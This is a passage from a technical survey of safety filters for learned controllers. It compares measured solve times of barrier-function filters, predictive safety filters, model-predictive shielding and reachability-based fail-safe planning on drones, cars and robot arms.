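Real tables are smaller, since many combinations never occur. An input cannot be at both of its limits at once, for instance.

For a simulated chain of five pendulums, with ten state variables and five inputs, Wabersich and colleagues had the filter solve an optimization problem with 55 variables in every cycle instead of using a table. Even the exact safe set took too long to compute, so they stopped after 24 hours and used an approximation that took about a second. Solving the optimization problem took 3.4 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. That is short compared with the chain's control period of 100 milliseconds but more than 20 times the motor's control period.

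### Reusing the last answer

*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that avoids both the table and most calls to a solver. The filter stores which conditions were active in the last cycle and uses them in the formula above to compute an answer. If no entry of λ is negative and every other condition holds, this answer is exactly the one a solver would return. Otherwise the filter calls the solver and stores the new set of active conditions. The method also works for nonlinear systems, where the regions have curved boundaries and a precomputed table would be hard to build.

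In a simulation of three drones flying among 16 obstacles, the program had nine inputs and 72 conditions (54 from barriers and 18 from input limits), the size in the last row of the table. The filter called the solver in only 112 of 2,000 cycles and was on average 6.74 times as fast as running OSQP in every cycle. In an aircraft example, the filter had to search for a new combination in 8 of 3,000 cycles.

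The method does not shorten the slowest cycle, because in the 112 cycles where the check failed, the filter ran both the check and the full optimisation. Those cycles may also come at bad moments, because the active conditions change when a drone gets close to something new.

Average speed matters more during training, when no vehicle needs the answer in real time. Mestres and colleagues trained an agent in 4,096 simulated environments at once, with a filter on every action. Reusing the previous answer shortened training iterations considerably compared with a QP solver, and the time saved grew with the number of obstacles. They point out that an earlier method for training with barrier filters allowed only one barrier condition, because solving a QP for every action took too long.

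### Timings on microcontrollers and drones

Small processors can run filters with one barrier condition quickly. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) reports a filter that took about 350 microseconds to compute on a Teensy microcontroller. When the pilot flew at 104 km/h towards a virtual wall, the filter stopped the drone 1.7 metres short of it. At 104 km/h, the drone travels about one centimetre while the filter computes.

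In *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation*, Kamaldar (2026) timed filters with neural barriers on an ESP32-S3, a microcontroller with a 240 MHz clock and 512 kilobytes of memory. A lane-keeping filter for a vehicle with two inputs took 98 microseconds. A pendulum filter took 511 microseconds because torque affects the angle only through the speed, so the filter needs second derivatives. The networks were small, with 1,249 parameters for lane keeping, and Kamaldar did not verify that they were valid barriers.

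On a drone that avoids obstacles using only its depth camera, every measured point is a possible obstacle. Misyats, Harms and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, merge the barriers h₁ to hₙ for all the points into one:

$$h = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\kappa h_i}$$

Combining the hᵢ into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them leaves the filter with a single condition, so it can use the closed form. The version tested on the drone also limits the influence of distant points. On the drone's onboard computer, a VOXL2 mini, the average solve time grew in proportion to the number of points, from 50 microseconds for 25 points to 400 microseconds for 200.

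The drone should also avoid flying sideways out of its camera's view. Adding two conditions for this ruled out the closed-form solution, so the researchers used the active-set solver qpOASES. It took 2 milliseconds on average, with spikes of up to 2.5 milliseconds when the drone could not fully meet the camera conditions. Both times are within the controller's 10-millisecond period.

| Filter | Processor | Typical time | Longest time |
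|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, table of 127 regions (Wabersich and colleagues) | dSPACE 1007 | 14.5–23.7 µs (mean) | 28.04 µs (all regions) |
| Lane keeping, 1 barrier, 2 inputs (Kamaldar) | ESP32-S3 | 98 µs (median) | 105 µs (observed) |
| Pendulum, 1 barrier, 1 input (Kamaldar) | ESP32-S3 | 511 µs (median) | 522 µs (observed) |
| Drone, 200 merged obstacles (Misyats and colleagues) | VOXL2 mini | 400 µs (mean) | not reported |
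| Drone, merged obstacles and camera conditions (Misyats and colleagues) | VOXL2 mini | 2 ms (mean) | 2.5 ms (observed) |

### Robot teams and arms

Every pair of robots in a team needs a condition to prevent collision, so the number of these conditions grows with the square of the team's size. The program for three drones had 48 conditions for obstacles and six for other drones, because it counted each pair twice, once for each drone. Among the same obstacles, ten drones would need 250 conditions in total, and a hundred would need 11,500, with 300 inputs to choose at once.

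If each of the hundred drones solved its own program, each program would have three inputs and 115 conditions, or fewer conditions if the drone ignored distant neighbours. Solving the programs separately relies on every drone doing its share of the avoidance, much as the separate shields for a platoon rely on every car running one.

A robot arm has few inputs, typically six or seven joints, but any of its links may hit something. With seven links and 20 obstacles, the filter must compute 140 distances in every cycle, each with its own condition. Computing the distances may well take longer than the optimisation, although this is inferred from the size of the problem, not measured.

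### Which part causes the delay

For a single barrier, the optimisation takes almost none of the time. In the lane-keeping filter, evaluating the neural network and its derivatives took 97.00 of the 98.18 microseconds, and the vehicle model and the QP together took about one microsecond. Computing the derivatives differently halved the total to 49 microseconds, while a faster QP solver could have saved at most 1%.

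Larger networks would be a problem on such a chip. Kamaldar's largest network had about 7,500 parameters and took 295 microseconds with the faster method. At the same rate per parameter, a network with three layers of 512 neurons, the size used in DeepReach, would take more than 20 milliseconds, twice the period of a 100 Hz controller.

On the drones, sensing and movement take longer than running the filter. The depth camera used by Misyats and colleagues delivers 15 images per second, so the newest image may be 67 milliseconds old. At its top test speed of 2.75 m/s, the drone travels about 18 centimetres in that time, compared with 7 millimetres during the slowest optimisation. The drone also has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and the researchers recommend tuning it to do so within 100 to 200 milliseconds. In one flight, the barrier value briefly fell below zero, which they attribute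 to obstacles that appeared suddenly, sensor noise and imperfect tracking of the commanded acceleration.

*Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) describes a similar mismatch. Two drones computed their barriers at 100 Hz on Teensy microcontrollers but received position data at only 20 Hz. For small filters like these, a faster solver would barely shorten the total reaction time. Solver speed matters more when many conditions apply at once, as in the drone team.

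### When the program has no solution

A solver may fail because of rounding errors, or because no permitted input satisfies the conditions. Autenrieb and colleagues propose distinguishing these cases with arithmetic that tracks rounding errors. The filter then reports that an input is certainly safe, that there is certainly no safe input, or that the numbers are too close to determine which.

In Kamaldar's pendulum example, the filter's optimization problem can have no solution even in a state that looks safe. The barrier is highest when the pendulum is upright, so its slope there is zero and the torque has no effect on the condition. If the pendulum swings through that point fast enough, the condition fails whatever torque the motor applies. On a grid of 25,036 states that counted as safe, 1,797 had no permitted torque that met the condition, and a better solver would not change this because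 the barrier causes the failure.

One common remedy is to add a slack variable δ, which relaxes the condition to a·u ≥ b − δ, and to penalize δ in the objective. For the robot near the disc, a penalty of ρδ leaves the answer unchanged as long as ρ is at least 0.39. A penalty of ρδ² always makes the filter violate the condition, by 1.75/(1 + 9ρ), even though a safe input exists. With either penalty, the relaxed program has a solution whenever some input satisfies the input limits, but the guarantee no longer holds when δ is above zero.

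Misyats and colleagues relax only the camera conditions and keep the obstacle condition strict. However, their program does not limit acceleration, so it can return a command that the motors cannot carry out.

Another remedy is a fallback input. Kamaldar suggests setting every input to the limit that raises the barrier fastest, as do Autenrieb and colleagues. This is the best available response but may not be enough. The fallback in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) keeps the drone within its acceleration limits but does not guarantee that the drone avoids obstacles.

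### When the answer comes late

A safe command can become unsafe while the filter is computing it. Suppose the filter for the robot near the disc takes 0.1 seconds, during which the robot keeps moving at the old command of (−1, 0). The robot is then at (1.4, 0), where the condition allows an approach speed of at most 0.343. The new command of 0.417, which was computed for the old position, exceeds that limit.

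*Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem for a spacecraft approaching a target, with a delay of 0.05 seconds. An ordinary filter briefly violated the barrier condition, although the spacecraft stayed in the safe set. A filter with a safety margin added to the condition did not violate it.

The margin has to cover how far the condition can drift while the old input is still acting and while the new one is on its way, so it grows in proportion to the delay. The spacecraft's limited thrust limits how large the margin can be. In this example, the filter needed a margin of about 0.0144, and the thrusters could support at most 0.0163. With the other settings unchanged, a delay of more than about 57 milliseconds would have made the guarantee impossible.

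Ogri and colleagues also reduced the number of optimisations from 2,401 to 142 by starting one only when the remaining margin ran low or the input had drifted too far from the proposed input. The guarantee requires a known upper limit on computing time, which they assumed rather than measured on hardware.

### Desktop averages and certified deadlines

An average solve time measured on a desktop does not show the slowest calls, so it cannot supply that limit. Kamaldar stresses that even the longest time observed on the real processor is not a bound. Each of those filters ran at 1,000 random states. If 1,000 independent calls all finish within a certain time, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of calls take longer. At 1,000 calls per second, a rate of 0.3% would mean three late answers per second.

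The finite-step algorithm gives certifiers a better starting point, because the number of inputs limits the number of steps. Autenrieb and colleagues note that converting this limit into microseconds still requires analyzing the compiled program on its processor. For a general-purpose solver, the designer also has to cap the number of iterations and show that the system stays safe if the solver reaches the cap without an answer.

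## Measured solve times of predictive safety filters

A barrier-function filter is fast because its designer found a valid barrier function beforehand. A predictive safety filter needs much less preparation, but its optimisation problem is far larger because in every control cycle it has to plan a sequence of inputs that ends in a safe state.

### Planning a way to safety

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, define the filter by an optimisation problem over the next N steps:

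$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0-u_p\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in X,\quad u_i\in U,\quad x_N\in S$$

Here x₀ is the current state, u_p is the agent's proposed input, f is the model of the system, and X and U are the sets of permitted states and inputs. S is the terminal set, in which a simple known controller can keep the system safe forever. The filter applies only the first input u₀ and plans again in the next cycle. If some safe plan starts with the agent's proposed input, the filter applies that input unchanged.

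Suppose a car must not cross a stop line. Once per second it can change its speed by up to 5 m/s, and it holds the new speed until the next step. The terminal set contains the states in which the car is stopped before the line. When the car is 12 metres from the line and moving at 10 m/s, the agent proposes to hold that speed. The car would then be 2 metres from the line after one step, and even under full braking it would travel another 5 metres. With a three-step horizon, the filter plans speeds of 8.5, 3.5 and 0 m/s, which cover exactly 12 metres, and applies the first by slowing the car to 8.5 m/s.

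The designer of this filter only had to know that a stationary car is safe, whereas a barrier function would have to be valid at every speed and distance in its safe set. The plan also respects the input limits from the start, and the filter can take the positions of new obstacles as data.

However, with a three-step horizon, the filter never lets the car drive faster than 10 m/s, even on an empty road, because it could not plan a stop from a higher speed. Allowing 30 m/s takes seven steps. A larger terminal set would also allow higher speeds, but the designer has to compute it beforehand.

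### When the solver finds no new plan

The old plan protects the system if the next solve fails. After one second, the car in the example is 3.5 metres from the line and moving at 8.5 m/s. The rest of the old plan slows it to 3.5 m/s and then to 0, which still stops it in time.

If the model is exact, the system arrives at the state x₁ that the previous plan predicted. The inputs u₁ to u_{N−1} therefore solve the same problem with a horizon of N − 1. When Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm cannot find a full-length plan, it solves this shorter problem, which must have a solution. After j failures in a row the horizon is N − j, and after N failures the system is in the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over. The argument requires only that a plan existed at the start.

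*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) uses a terminal controller that keeps the system's state inside the terminal set. Dropping the first input of the old plan and appending this controller's next input gives another valid, full-length plan without optimisation.

Real systems deviate from their models, so the old plan may no longer fit. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits along the plan, to leave room for later corrections. At step i, they reduce the limits by the fraction

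$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{i/2}}{1-\rho^{1/2}}$$

where ε sets the amount of tightening and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback corrects a deviation. In their simulation of a pendulum, ε was 0.02, ρ was 0.99 and the horizon was 20 steps. By the last step, the plan could use only about 62% of each limit. A longer horizon thus costs some freedom of movement as well as computing time.

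Model error also weakens the protection against missed deadlines. The theorem shows that a shorter plan exists with a chosen probability, but the solver still has to find it in time. If it doesn't, replaying the stored inputs is not enough, because the system's state differs slightly from the one they were planned for. To handle timeouts, a designer would have to implement the tracking controller that the proof assumes exists.

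If the error exceeds what the tightening allows for, there may be no safe plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds an optimisation problem with relaxed limits. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back towards states with a safe plan, but the filter then has to solve two problems per cycle.

### Work per iteration

The Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadrotor, has 12 state variables and 4 inputs. A 20-step plan therefore has 20 × (12 + 4) = 320 unknowns, whereas a barrier-function filter for the same drone would have four. Many solvers solve a new system of linear equations in each iteration. For 320 unknowns and no special structure, this takes on the order of 320³, or 33 million, operations.

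Each state depends only on the state and input one step earlier, so a solver can work backwards through the plan and handle 16 unknowns at a time. This takes on the order of 20 × 16³, or about 82,000, operations. In general, for n states, m inputs and a horizon of N steps, this method reduces the operation count from the order of (N(n+m))³ to N(n+m)³, a factor of N², which is 400 here. Doubling the horizon then doubles the work instead of multiplying it by eight.

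Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Code Generation and Conic Constraints for Model-Predictive Control on Microcontrollers with Conic-TinyMPC*, reduce computation further by using a fixed linear model. Their solver computes the necessary matrices before the flight and only multiplies them by vectors during it, so the work per step grows with the square of the number of variables instead of the cube. Each iteration takes about 5,000 operations.

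The drone's microcontroller runs at 168 MHz and the filter at 50 Hz, so each decision has about 3.4 million clock cycles. Twenty iterations would take about 655 million operations without the structure, 1.6 million with it, and 100,000 with the stored matrices. These counts ignore constant factors, but the first is clearly too high for this chip to finish in time.

Memory is equally limited. In a benchmark with 10 states and 5 inputs, the general-purpose solver OSQP exceeded the 128 kilobytes of memory on a similar microcontroller at a horizon of 32 steps, while Conic-TinyMPC could handle 100 steps. Conic-TinyMPC was also up to 7.2 times as fast as OSQP per iteration. The original *TinyMPC* (2023) was up to 8.85 times as fast as OSQP.

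Graphics processors are harder to use for predictive safety filters than for grids, because the backward pass handles steps one at a time. MPCGPU, a 2024 solver by Adabag and colleagues, uses an iterative method that can handle many steps at once.

### Nonlinear motion, obstacles and uncertainty

If the motion is nonlinear, a solver usually approximates it with a linear model around a first guess, solves the resulting quadratic program, and repeats this around the improved plan. The solve time grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. A common shortcut called the real-time iteration performs only one round per control cycle, starting from the previous plan. This keeps the running time short and fairly predictable, but the plan may satisfy the equations of motion only approximately.

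Obstacles make the set of permitted plans non-convex. A car heading for a post can pass it on the left or the right, but the average of those two plans hits the post. A solver that improves one plan step by step may get stuck on the blocked side, so a failed solve does not prove that no safe plan exists. Trying every combination of sides is rarely practical, since nine obstacles already give 512 combinations.

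Tightening the limits by fixed amounts adds no unknowns, but some filters must also compute how uncertainty grows along the plan, which can add many. Describing an ellipsoid around each predicted state of the Crazyflie takes 78 numbers per step, compared with 16 for the plan itself.

### Race cars and quadrotors

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a filter on a real car at 1:28 scale. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) reports simulations of a pendulum and of a similar car among nine obstacles. Wabersich and colleagues, who used a precomputed table for their electric motor, also simulated a predictive filter that keeps a full-size car near the centre of its lane at 30 km/h.

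| System | States, inputs | Horizon | Processor | Control period | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real miniature car (Tearle and colleagues) | 6, 2 | 60 | laptop, Core i7 | 12.5 ms | not reported |
| Simulated miniature car (Didier and Zeilinger) | 5, 2 | 50 | not reported | 20 ms | 500 ms (mean) |
| Simulated pendulum (Didier and Zeilinger) | 2, 1 | 10 | not reported | 100 ms | 21 ms (mean) |
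| Simulated lane keeping (Wabersich and colleagues) | 6, 1 | 80 | not reported | 50 ms | 5.95 ms per step |
| Real Crazyflie (Mahajan and colleagues) | 12, 4 | 20 | 168 MHz microcontroller | 20 ms | at most 20 iterations |

The lane-keeping filter had the longest horizon and the shortest reported time, largely because its model is linear. The filter for the simulated miniature car took 25 control periods to make one decision, while the filter for the real car finished within its control period despite a longer horizon. Their times are not directly comparable because the simulated car's filter solved two problems per cycle and had to avoid nine obstacles, whereas the real car's filter kept the car on a track and performed a single real-time iteration.

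Tearle and colleagues also turned the track limits and the terminal set into soft constraints so that the problem always had a solution. They computed the terminal set for 21 road curvatures and tested it from 1,000 random starting points, but its guarantee does not cover the change from one curvature to the next. The filter still kept the car on the track when a driver deliberately steered towards the wall, and it protected a neural network that was learning to race. These results are good evidence that the filter works on that track, although the formal guarantee did not strictly apply.

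On the Crazyflie, the filter kept the drone within 0.6 metres while an ordinary controller directed it 1.2 metres to either side. The limit of 20 iterations makes the running time predictable, but a solver that stops early may return a plan that breaks the constraints. In a rocket-landing benchmark that Mahajan and colleagues ran on a faster microcontroller, constraint violations were negligible with 10 milliseconds per decision but substantial with 2 milliseconds. The Crazyflie model is a linear approximation around hovering, so it becomes less accurate at steep angles.

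Small chips can also run nonlinear planning. *NMPCM* (2025) reports a nonlinear controller for four types of quadrotor on a Teensy 4.1 microcontroller. With one integrator setting, the solver failed once the horizon exceeded 18. Although this was a flight controller with no separate agent to correct, a safety filter would face a similar limit.

### Longest times

Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026), in *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC*, looked for the longest solve time on a Crazyflie drone that replanned 15 steps ahead at 500 Hz, which leaves 2 milliseconds per plan. They used DAQP, an active-set solver whose sequence of steps depends only on the drone's current state. The possible states fall into finitely many regions, and the solver takes the same steps for every state in a region. The researchers therefore timed one state from each region on the real chip and took the maximum.

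In experiments by Wikner and colleagues, DAQP was consistently faster than TinyMPC, and they could use their analysis to accept or reject a design before the flight. The result covers only states similar to those in a recorded test flight. They also relaxed some formal assumptions because the drone's operating system can interrupt the solver and the chip rounds numbers more coarsely than the analysis assumes.

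The controller limits only the motor commands and has no terminal set, so it is not a safety filter. Keeping the drone inside a box would add six position limits per step, or 90 in total, to the 120 input limits. This would probably create many more regions to check.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) compares a filtered agent with a conventional predictive planner for a drifting car. The agent and its filter were 3.6 times as fast as the planner on average and 4.1 times as fast in the slowest case. Both systems also needed a tracking controller that took 48 milliseconds on average, so the speedup for the whole system was smaller.

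The study suggests omitting the filter after sufficient training when computation time is limited. This would also remove the safety guarantee, and the Snake experiments showed that an agent trained with a shield may do badly without it.

### Learning the filter or the plan

Because the solver's answer depends only on its inputs, a neural network can learn to approximate it. Didier and Zeilinger trained a network to estimate how far a state is from having a safe plan. If the network accepts the state that the agent's action would lead to, the filter allows the action after 0.26 milliseconds. Otherwise, the filter solves two small problems to find a better action, which takes 37 milliseconds on average. Both times are far below the original 500 milliseconds, but correcting an action still takes longer on average than the 20-millisecond control period.

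Using the network shifts much of the computation to before deployment. Collecting 18 million examples took 36 hours on 48 processor cores, and training took another 2.2 hours. The network receives only the car's state, so moving an obstacle would require new examples. The guarantee is also weaker. If the network's error is small enough everywhere, the system converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set that may extend slightly beyond the set.

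Using a neural network instead of the exact filter does not always save much time. For the lane-keeping car, Wabersich and colleagues used a network with two layers of 2,048 neurons to compare 128 candidate steering angles. This took 5.47 milliseconds, compared with 5.95 milliseconds for the exact filter. However, the network always performs the same number of operations, and parallel hardware can evaluate many states at once, which is useful during training.

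*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) reports a solve time of less than 5 milliseconds for a filter that rates states and actions together. In the same study, conventional predictive control with 15 or 20 steps also took less than the control period on average, but that average includes only optimisation time.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* describes tests of a learned filter on a full-size experimental car that shared control with a driver on a closed course. Finding the exact safe set required too much computation, so the researchers evaluated the network against a larger one trained for longer. This comparison would not reveal errors that both networks share.

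In the method of Clement and colleagues, a network proposes a complete plan, and a program simulates it and checks every limit. If the plan is valid and its cost is not much higher than the stored plan's, the system follows it. Otherwise it follows the stored plan. An inaccurate network therefore worsens performance but cannot make the system unsafe, provided that the model is exact and a valid plan exists at the start.

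The system was tested in simulations of a quadrotor, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm. Once it had a valid first plan, it never had to solve an optimisation problem. In runs that both it and conventional nonlinear optimisation completed, their control costs were on average within 0.3% of each other. The system used between 97.2% and 99.1% of the network's plans, and training took at most 1.7 hours on a graphics processor.

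This is the strongest evidence that learning can replace repeated optimisation without weakening the guarantee. But the network controls the system directly. To filter another agent's actions, it would have to plan a safe continuation after each proposed action.

### Model-predictive shielding

A filter can also simulate a fixed backup policy instead of planning. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, calls a state recoverable if the backup policy leads from it to a known safe region within N steps without an accident. For each action the agent proposes, the filter predicts the next state and simulates the backup policy from there. It allows the action if the predicted state is recoverable and otherwise uses the backup policy.

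The proof is similar to the fallback argument. If the current state is recoverable, either the agent's action leads to another recoverable state, or the backup policy takes over and continues on a path that already ends in the safe region.

The program simulates at most N steps, so its running time grows linearly with the horizon and is easy to bound. Simulating a 200-step manoeuvre at 500 operations per step takes 100,000 operations, or 0.1 milliseconds at a billion operations per second. A timeout is harmless as long as the program can still run the backup policy, because it can treat any state it has not finished checking as unrecoverable. Backup barrier functions also simulate a manoeuvre, but they must solve an optimisation problem too.

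The simpler method intervenes more abruptly. With full braking as the backup policy, it would slow the car 12 metres from the stop line to 5 m/s, compared with 8.5 m/s under the predictive filter. Like a backup barrier, it also rejects states that are recoverable only by a manoeuvre other than the backup policy. Bastani suggests training the backup policy by reinforcement learning, which can enlarge the set of recoverable states without affecting the guarantee.

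The method was tested on a simulated cart-pole with a horizon of 100 steps. The agent was trained on runs of 200 steps and stayed safe at that length even without a shield. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded agent spent almost no time in safe states, while the shielded one remained safe throughout. A version that could never leave the region around the upright position was also safe, but it barely moved.

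Bastani assumes a known model without random disturbances. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the approach to systems with such disturbances, where a single simulated path is not enough to show that a state is recoverable.

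## Tests of online reachability checks on vehicles and robots

A backup manoeuvre that is safe if the car ahead keeps its speed may end in a crash if that car brakes. Fail-safe motion planning therefore checks the manoeuvre against everything other road users could legally do, and repeats the check in every planning cycle. Researchers have tested this approach on full-size cars and on robot arms working next to people.

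### One planning cycle

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the cycle for a car:

1. For each road user, the program computes all the places it could legally occupy at each moment of the next few seconds. Engineers call this set-based prediction.
2. It takes an intended trajectory from any planner, learned or not.
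3. It looks for the latest point on that trajectory from which the car can still avoid all the predicted sets.
4. From that point, it plans a short emergency manoeuvre that avoids the sets and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill in a permitted place.
5. If this succeeds in time, the car follows the intended trajectory and keeps the new manoeuvre in reserve. Otherwise it stays on the last verified trajectory, including its emergency manoeuvre.

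The old manoeuvre remains safe because the earlier prediction covered everything other road users could legally have done since. As with predictive safety filters, a late answer slows the vehicle's progress but does not make it unsafe.

Suppose the car ahead is moving at 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², and never exceeds 13.9 m/s. It will have travelled between 7.5 and 12.4 metres after one second, between 10 and 26 after two seconds, and between 10 and 68 after five seconds. A comfortable plan may use the most likely distance after five seconds, 50 metres, but the emergency manoeuvre has to work even if the car ahead stops after 10 metres.

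Pek and Althoff plan the manoeuvre over five seconds, in 20 steps. They split the planning into a braking problem and a steering problem, both convex, so the solver can't get stuck on a poor local solution. However, the split can miss manoeuvres that require closely coordinated braking and steering.

### Describing sets with zonotopes

A car's possible positions form a region of the road, but many checks also have to track speeds, angles and errors. A common way to store such sets is the zonotope, which consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to g_k, called generators:

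$$Z = \{\, c + \beta_1 g_1 + \dots + \beta_k g_k \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\}$$

In two dimensions, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a square, and adding (1, 1) turns it into a hexagon.

Suppose a car follows a planned path with a position error e of at most 1 metre and a speed error s of at most 1 m/s. Every second, its controller sets a new speed that should remove half the position error, and gusts of wind change that speed by up to 0.5 m/s. The errors one second later are

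$$e' = e + s, \qquad s' = -\tfrac{1}{2}e + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.5$$

A program applies a linear map to a zonotope by applying it to the centre and each generator. Here (1, 0) becomes (1, −0.5), and (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). The program adds two zonotopes by adding their centres and combining their lists of generators, so the wind contributes the generator (0, 0.5). The new set has three generators, and the largest position error is the sum of the absolute values of their first entries, which is 2 metres.

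Each step adds a generator, so the computation slows down as the list grows. Programs therefore shorten the list from time to time by replacing several generators with a box that encloses them. The table shows the effect of doing this after every step.

| Steps | Generators without reduction | Largest position error without reduction | Largest position error with a box after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
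| 1 | 3 | 2 m | 2 m |
| 2 | 4 | 2 m | 3 m |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 10 | 12 | 1.7 m | 48 m |

After one step, the box includes a car that is both 2 metres too far ahead and 1 m/s too fast. The controller rules out that combination, but the box loses the correlation between the two errors, so a stable car appears unstable in the calculation. Practical tools keep the most important generators and enclose only the rest in a box.

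If the motion is nonlinear, the program can use a linear approximation and add a set that covers the largest possible error. A larger reachable set produces a larger approximation error, which makes the next reachable set larger.

### Tests with cars

Test drives with this kind of check go back at least to *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014), which used an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. A 2020 study of fail-safe planning by Christian Pek and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* drew wider attention. They combined the check with three driving programs and simulated two traffic scenes based on recorded traffic.

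Five outside experts assessed that study in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*. Benjamin Heydecker accepted that the check prevented collisions in the specified environments, but expected slow, stop-and-go driving. In one example, the car detoured around a pedestrian on the pavement in case they stepped into the road. John McDermid pointed to a figure in which the car spent more than half the time on a fail-safe path.

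Pek and Althoff tested the method on a real BMW 7 Series in 127 driving experiments at up to 15 m/s. They describe three in detail:

| Situation | Emergency manoeuvre | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Foam car in the lane, with a planner that chose speeds and swerves at random | braking to a standstill | 13 ms |
| Simulated car that cut in and braked hard | swerving onto the shoulder | 26 ms |
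| Foam pedestrian with simulated movement | swerving into the next lane, then stopping | 23 ms |

The car did not collide in any of the 127 experiments, although its processor ran at only 1.2 GHz to save energy and limit heat. The random planner is an especially useful test because the check is supposed to work however bad the intended trajectory is.

The researchers also recorded four human-driven trips along a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon traffic. They ran the check on the recordings afterwards, treating the driver's current input as the intended trajectory. Prediction took 20 milliseconds on average and planning took another 16, which would be fast enough for a planner that updates 20 times a second.

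In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. That sounds low, but it amounts to about four failures a minute, though several came from the same situation. From the published percentages, the causes break down as follows:

| Cause | Failed checks |
|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Uncertain information about the surroundings | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 |
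| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 |
| Solver found no manoeuvre although the situation was safe | 14 |
| Vehicle that left the mapped area | 7 |

Pek and Althoff count the first three causes as justified interventions and the others as false alarms. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Missing traffic rules were a bigger problem for this car than computing speed. Only the 14 solver failures were computational, and the researchers attribute those to numerical problems and their software interface, not a lack of time.

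The failure rate is much lower than McDermid's observation suggests, but the two are hard to compare because the human driver had the right of way on most of the route, while the 2020 study tested driving programs in selected scenes.

The assumption that others drive legally also drew criticism from Ron Chrisley, who argued that a system based on how people actually behave might prevent collisions that this one would not. Pek and Althoff's prediction adjusts when a particular road user breaks a rule, but it can't cover every violation in advance. If it did, it would have to allow for oncoming cars swerving across the centre line at any moment, and on many roads no plan would pass the check.

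More recent work uses reachable sets to correct a plan as well as to reject it. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) changes only the part of a trajectory that breaks a traffic rule. In 150 recorded scenarios, repairs took 114 milliseconds on average, and more than 96% of them took less than 200 milliseconds. Repair succeeded in 98.9% of cases for the stop-line rule but in only 75% for right of way at junctions, partly because the computed sets were larger than the true ones. When a repair fails, the car still needs a fail-safe manoeuvre.

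The same study includes a test of the repair program on a Volkswagen van whose planner ignored stop lines. The van stopped at the line as required, but for about five seconds instead of three, because processing the sensor data slowed down planning, monitoring and repair. The delay was harmless in this test, but it shows that timings measured on an otherwise idle computer can be too low.

The check doesn't depend on how the intended trajectory was generated. *SanDRA* (2025) uses it with a large language model that makes driving decisions, and computes fail-safe solutions in parallel.

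### Robot arms near people

A robot arm is in some ways an easier case than a car because it can usually stop within a fraction of a second and counts as safe once stationary. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) presents a shield that uses this ability to stop safely when a learned policy controls the arm. The shield follows each piece of intended motion with a braking manoeuvre along the same path, so the arm does not leave its intended path as it stops.

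*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a system called SARA shield. The system encloses each human body part and each link of the robot arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. It assumes that body parts can move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s. If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, a hand can move at most 32 centimetres in that time, so the predicted sets stay small.

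SARA shield lets the arm touch a person while it is still moving, provided its kinetic energy is low enough not to injure them. The limit depends heavily on whether the arm could clamp the person against something. For a sharp edge touching a hand, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand is trapped and 0.375 joules if the hand can move away. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the arm may move about four times as fast in the second case.

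To compare methods, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated how far an arm with a blunt tool would have got along its planned path:

| Method | Share of motion completed | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms |
| Stop at the last moment before possible contact | 59.2% | 0.15 ms |
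| Limit contact energy, always assuming clamping | 82.3% | 0.36 ms |
| SARA shield, which determines whether clamping is possible | 92.6% | 0.41 ms |

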